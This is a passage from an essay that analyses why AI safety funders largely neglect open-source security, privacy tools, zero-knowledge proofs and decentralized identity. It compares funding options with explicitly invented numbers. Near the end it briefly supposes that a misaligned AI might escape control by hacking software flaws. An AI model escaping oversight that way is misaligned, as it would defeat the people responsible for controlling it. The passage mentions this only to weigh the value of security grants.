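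A shortage of staff explains why Coefficient turns down particular good projects, but not why whole subjects receive almost nothing, since Coefficient chooses which specialists to hire and which gaps to have them look for. It can also act quickly when convinced. Just 12 days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

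For open-source software, Coefficient could get around its shortage of expert grantmakers by giving to an intermediary. Alpha-Omega already channels company money to maintainers, and a $10 million grant to it might take no more of Coefficient's time than one of the same size for alignment research. Coefficient would need to specify that software protecting AI laboratories, hospitals and power networks comes first, because an intermediary serving the whole software industry might otherwise have different priorities. NLnet could do the same for privacy tools, though its small grants might limit how much money it could use. Proofs for AI audits have no obvious intermediary, so the shortage is a better excuse there.

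### What the main donor will support

In 2024 Good Ventures said it would leave some areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking, and by default would not enter new causes in the near term. It said that covering so many subjects had stretched its leaders too thin. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision, and it accepted that it was probably giving up significant opportunities.

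Cryptography does not seem to have been one of the areas Good Ventures left. Within AI safety, Todd listed the affected categories as many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on digital sentience, the rationality community (a movement concerned with clear reasoning) and outreach to high schools. He estimated that organizations in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money and faced a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. Commenters on *Linkpost An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) mentioned wild animals, invertebrates and digital minds. Neither list includes privacy or software security.

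Good Ventures also kept funding cryptography. The Illinois grant and probably the largest OpenMined grant came in 2025. Good Ventures' reluctance to enter new causes therefore can't have ruled out cryptography for AI audits. It might have ruled out general-purpose privacy tools or software maintenance, if Good Ventures regarded them as new causes, but there is no record of anyone asking.

Dustin Moskovitz objected in the comments on Berger's post when readers reduced his concerns to bad publicity. He said that energy, attention, capacity for stress and political influence were more limited than money, and that he couldn't separate himself from responsibility for what grantees did. By that standard, software repairs should be easy to support, because few people would ask him to defend them. Anonymous payments would be much harder to support, because he might have to spend months answering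 for the system if criminals used it.

The limits have since loosened. According to an October 2025 update under Berger's post, Good Ventures was again open to work on digital minds, and would consider more right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas case by case. Coefficient also advises more than 20 other donors, to whom it can recommend projects that Good Ventures declines. Coefficient estimates that its recommendations to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants (those that only just merit funding), without specifying whether any of the recommended projects involve cryptography. Since other donors are available, the 2024 rule can't fully explain why the gap remains.

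### Dangerous tools and the collapse of FTX

Some privacy tools could help attackers, so a cautious funder might avoid the whole field. The only sign of this concern in Coefficient's calls is a general request that all applicants to its governance call identify the most important ways their projects could fail or do harm. No statement from a funder refusing a privacy project on these grounds has turned up, though a dedicated search might find one.

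Fear of misuse would be a good reason not to fund some tools, such as hosting that nobody can switch off, but not a good reason to refuse software repairs or private audits. Coefficient already makes similar distinctions elsewhere, since it funds tests of AI hacking ability that an attacker might also find useful.

The effect of FTX is equally uncertain. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, gave AI safety projects an estimated $32 million in 2022 before the exchange collapsed. The scandal may well have made funders want to avoid cryptocurrency and any technology associated with it. None seems to have said so, although this is again not based on a dedicated search. In the 2024 discussion, Moskovitz mentioned FTX mainly as another large donor whose disappearance had left him worried about the field's dependence on him.

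The timing of the OpenMined grants also counts against this explanation. Open Philanthropy made its first, small grant seven months before the collapse and gave $6 million ten months after it. But OpenMined isn't a blockchain company, so the grants don't show how the funder views those companies. A funder could be comfortable with zero-knowledge proofs and still avoid any project that sells its own tokens. A founder who profits from a rising token price does deserve more scrutiny than a volunteer who maintains a compression library.

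### The reasons, technology by technology

The table below rates each reason as an argument against funding a technology, whether or not any funder holds it. A reason rated "strong" would justify holding back.

| Reason | Open-source security | General-purpose privacy tools | Zero-knowledge proofs | Decentralized identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It isn't AI safety | Weak for software that protects AI systems or infrastructure | Moderate, depending on how likely an AI-backed dictatorship seems | Weak for audits, strong for blockchains | Strong |
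| It will come too late | Weak for repairs, moderate for rewriting old code | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Others will pay | Weak for neglected libraries | Moderate | Weak for audits, strong for blockchains | Strong |
| Grantmakers are too few | Weak if an intermediary chooses the projects | Moderate | Moderate, since judging them takes expertise | Strong, given the small benefit |
| The main donor objects | Weak, with no sign of an objection | Unclear | Weak for audits, which it already funds | Unclear |
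| Attackers could benefit | Weak | Strong for anonymous access to dangerous abilities, weak for health data | Weak for audits | Moderate, since governments could coerce users |
| It is too close to cryptocurrency | Weak | Moderate for tools that depend on blockchain payments | Weak for audits | Weak for government wallets, moderate for token-based systems |

Decentralized identity is the only one of these technologies that funders have several strong reasons to avoid. Even so, a small study of credential rental would be cheap enough to justify. For zero-knowledge proofs, the strength of the case against funding depends almost entirely on whether the project is for audits or blockchains.

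### A comparison with invented numbers

Even if every reason for ignoring open-source security is weak, alignment research may still be a better use of the money. One way to compare them is to estimate how much of the total catastrophic AI risk a $10 million grant would remove. This requires multiplying four numbers:

1. the share of the total risk that lies on the route the grant addresses, such as hacking;
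2. the part of that risk the work would remove if it succeeded;
3. the chance that it would succeed;
4. the chance that nobody else would have paid for it.

All the inputs in this example are invented.

| Input | Open-source security | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total risk on this route | 20% | 60% |
| Part of it removed if the work succeeds | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of success | 50% | 30% |
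| Chance nobody else would have paid | 30% | 80% |
| Share of total risk removed | 0.03% | 0.0144% |

For open-source security, the calculation is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03 per cent. For alignment research, it is 0.6 × 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0144 per cent. On these numbers, open-source security removes about twice as much risk for the same money.

The result is fragile. Alignment research comes out ahead if hacking accounts for less than 9.6 per cent of the total risk instead of 20 per cent, or if the chance that nobody else would have paid for the security work falls below 14.4 per cent. That chance could fall so low if companies start giving maintainers much more cash.

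Supporters of alignment research and supporters of d/acc could accept the same formula and still recommend opposite grants. They would disagree most about how much of the total risk comes through hacking. Kokotajlo thinks the most powerful AIs have to be aligned, so someone who agrees with him might put that share at 5 per cent. The security grant would then remove 0.0075 per cent of the total risk, about half as much as the alignment grant. A d/acc supporter might put the share at 30 per cent and give the alignment project only a 10 per cent chance of success. The security grant would then remove 0.045 per cent of the total risk, about nine times the alignment grant's 0.0048 per cent.

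They would also dispute how much risk successful security work removes. The example assumes that $10 million could remove 1 per cent of the risk from hacking, ten times the figure for alignment. That is too optimistic if an attacker needs only one flaw and the grant leaves hundreds unfixed. If the figure were 0.1 per cent for both, the security grant would remove about a fifth as much risk as the alignment grant.

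The routes also overlap, because a misaligned AI might escape by hacking, and better software and better alignment would then each reduce the same risk. If half of the 60 per cent on the alignment route involves software flaws, the security grant would address 50 per cent of the total risk instead of 20, and its estimated benefit would rise to 0.075 per cent. But fixing software flaws might do little to stop a superintelligence, so using the same 1 per cent for both kinds of attacker probably exaggerates the benefit.

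If Coefficient has less staff time to spare than money, comparing the grants by dollars may be a mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a grantmaker needs six months to arrange the security grant and two for the alignment grant. The security grant then removes 0.005 per cent of the risk per month of staff time, and the alignment grant 0.0072 per cent. Giving through an intermediary could reverse the order again by cutting the six months to two.

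A funder could improve some of these inputs fairly cheaply. It could ask which important libraries already have paid maintainers, and run a trial with twenty libraries to measure how many more flaws a paid maintainer repairs. The two camps disagree most about how much of the total risk comes from hacking, which no trial can measure because the catastrophe has never happened.
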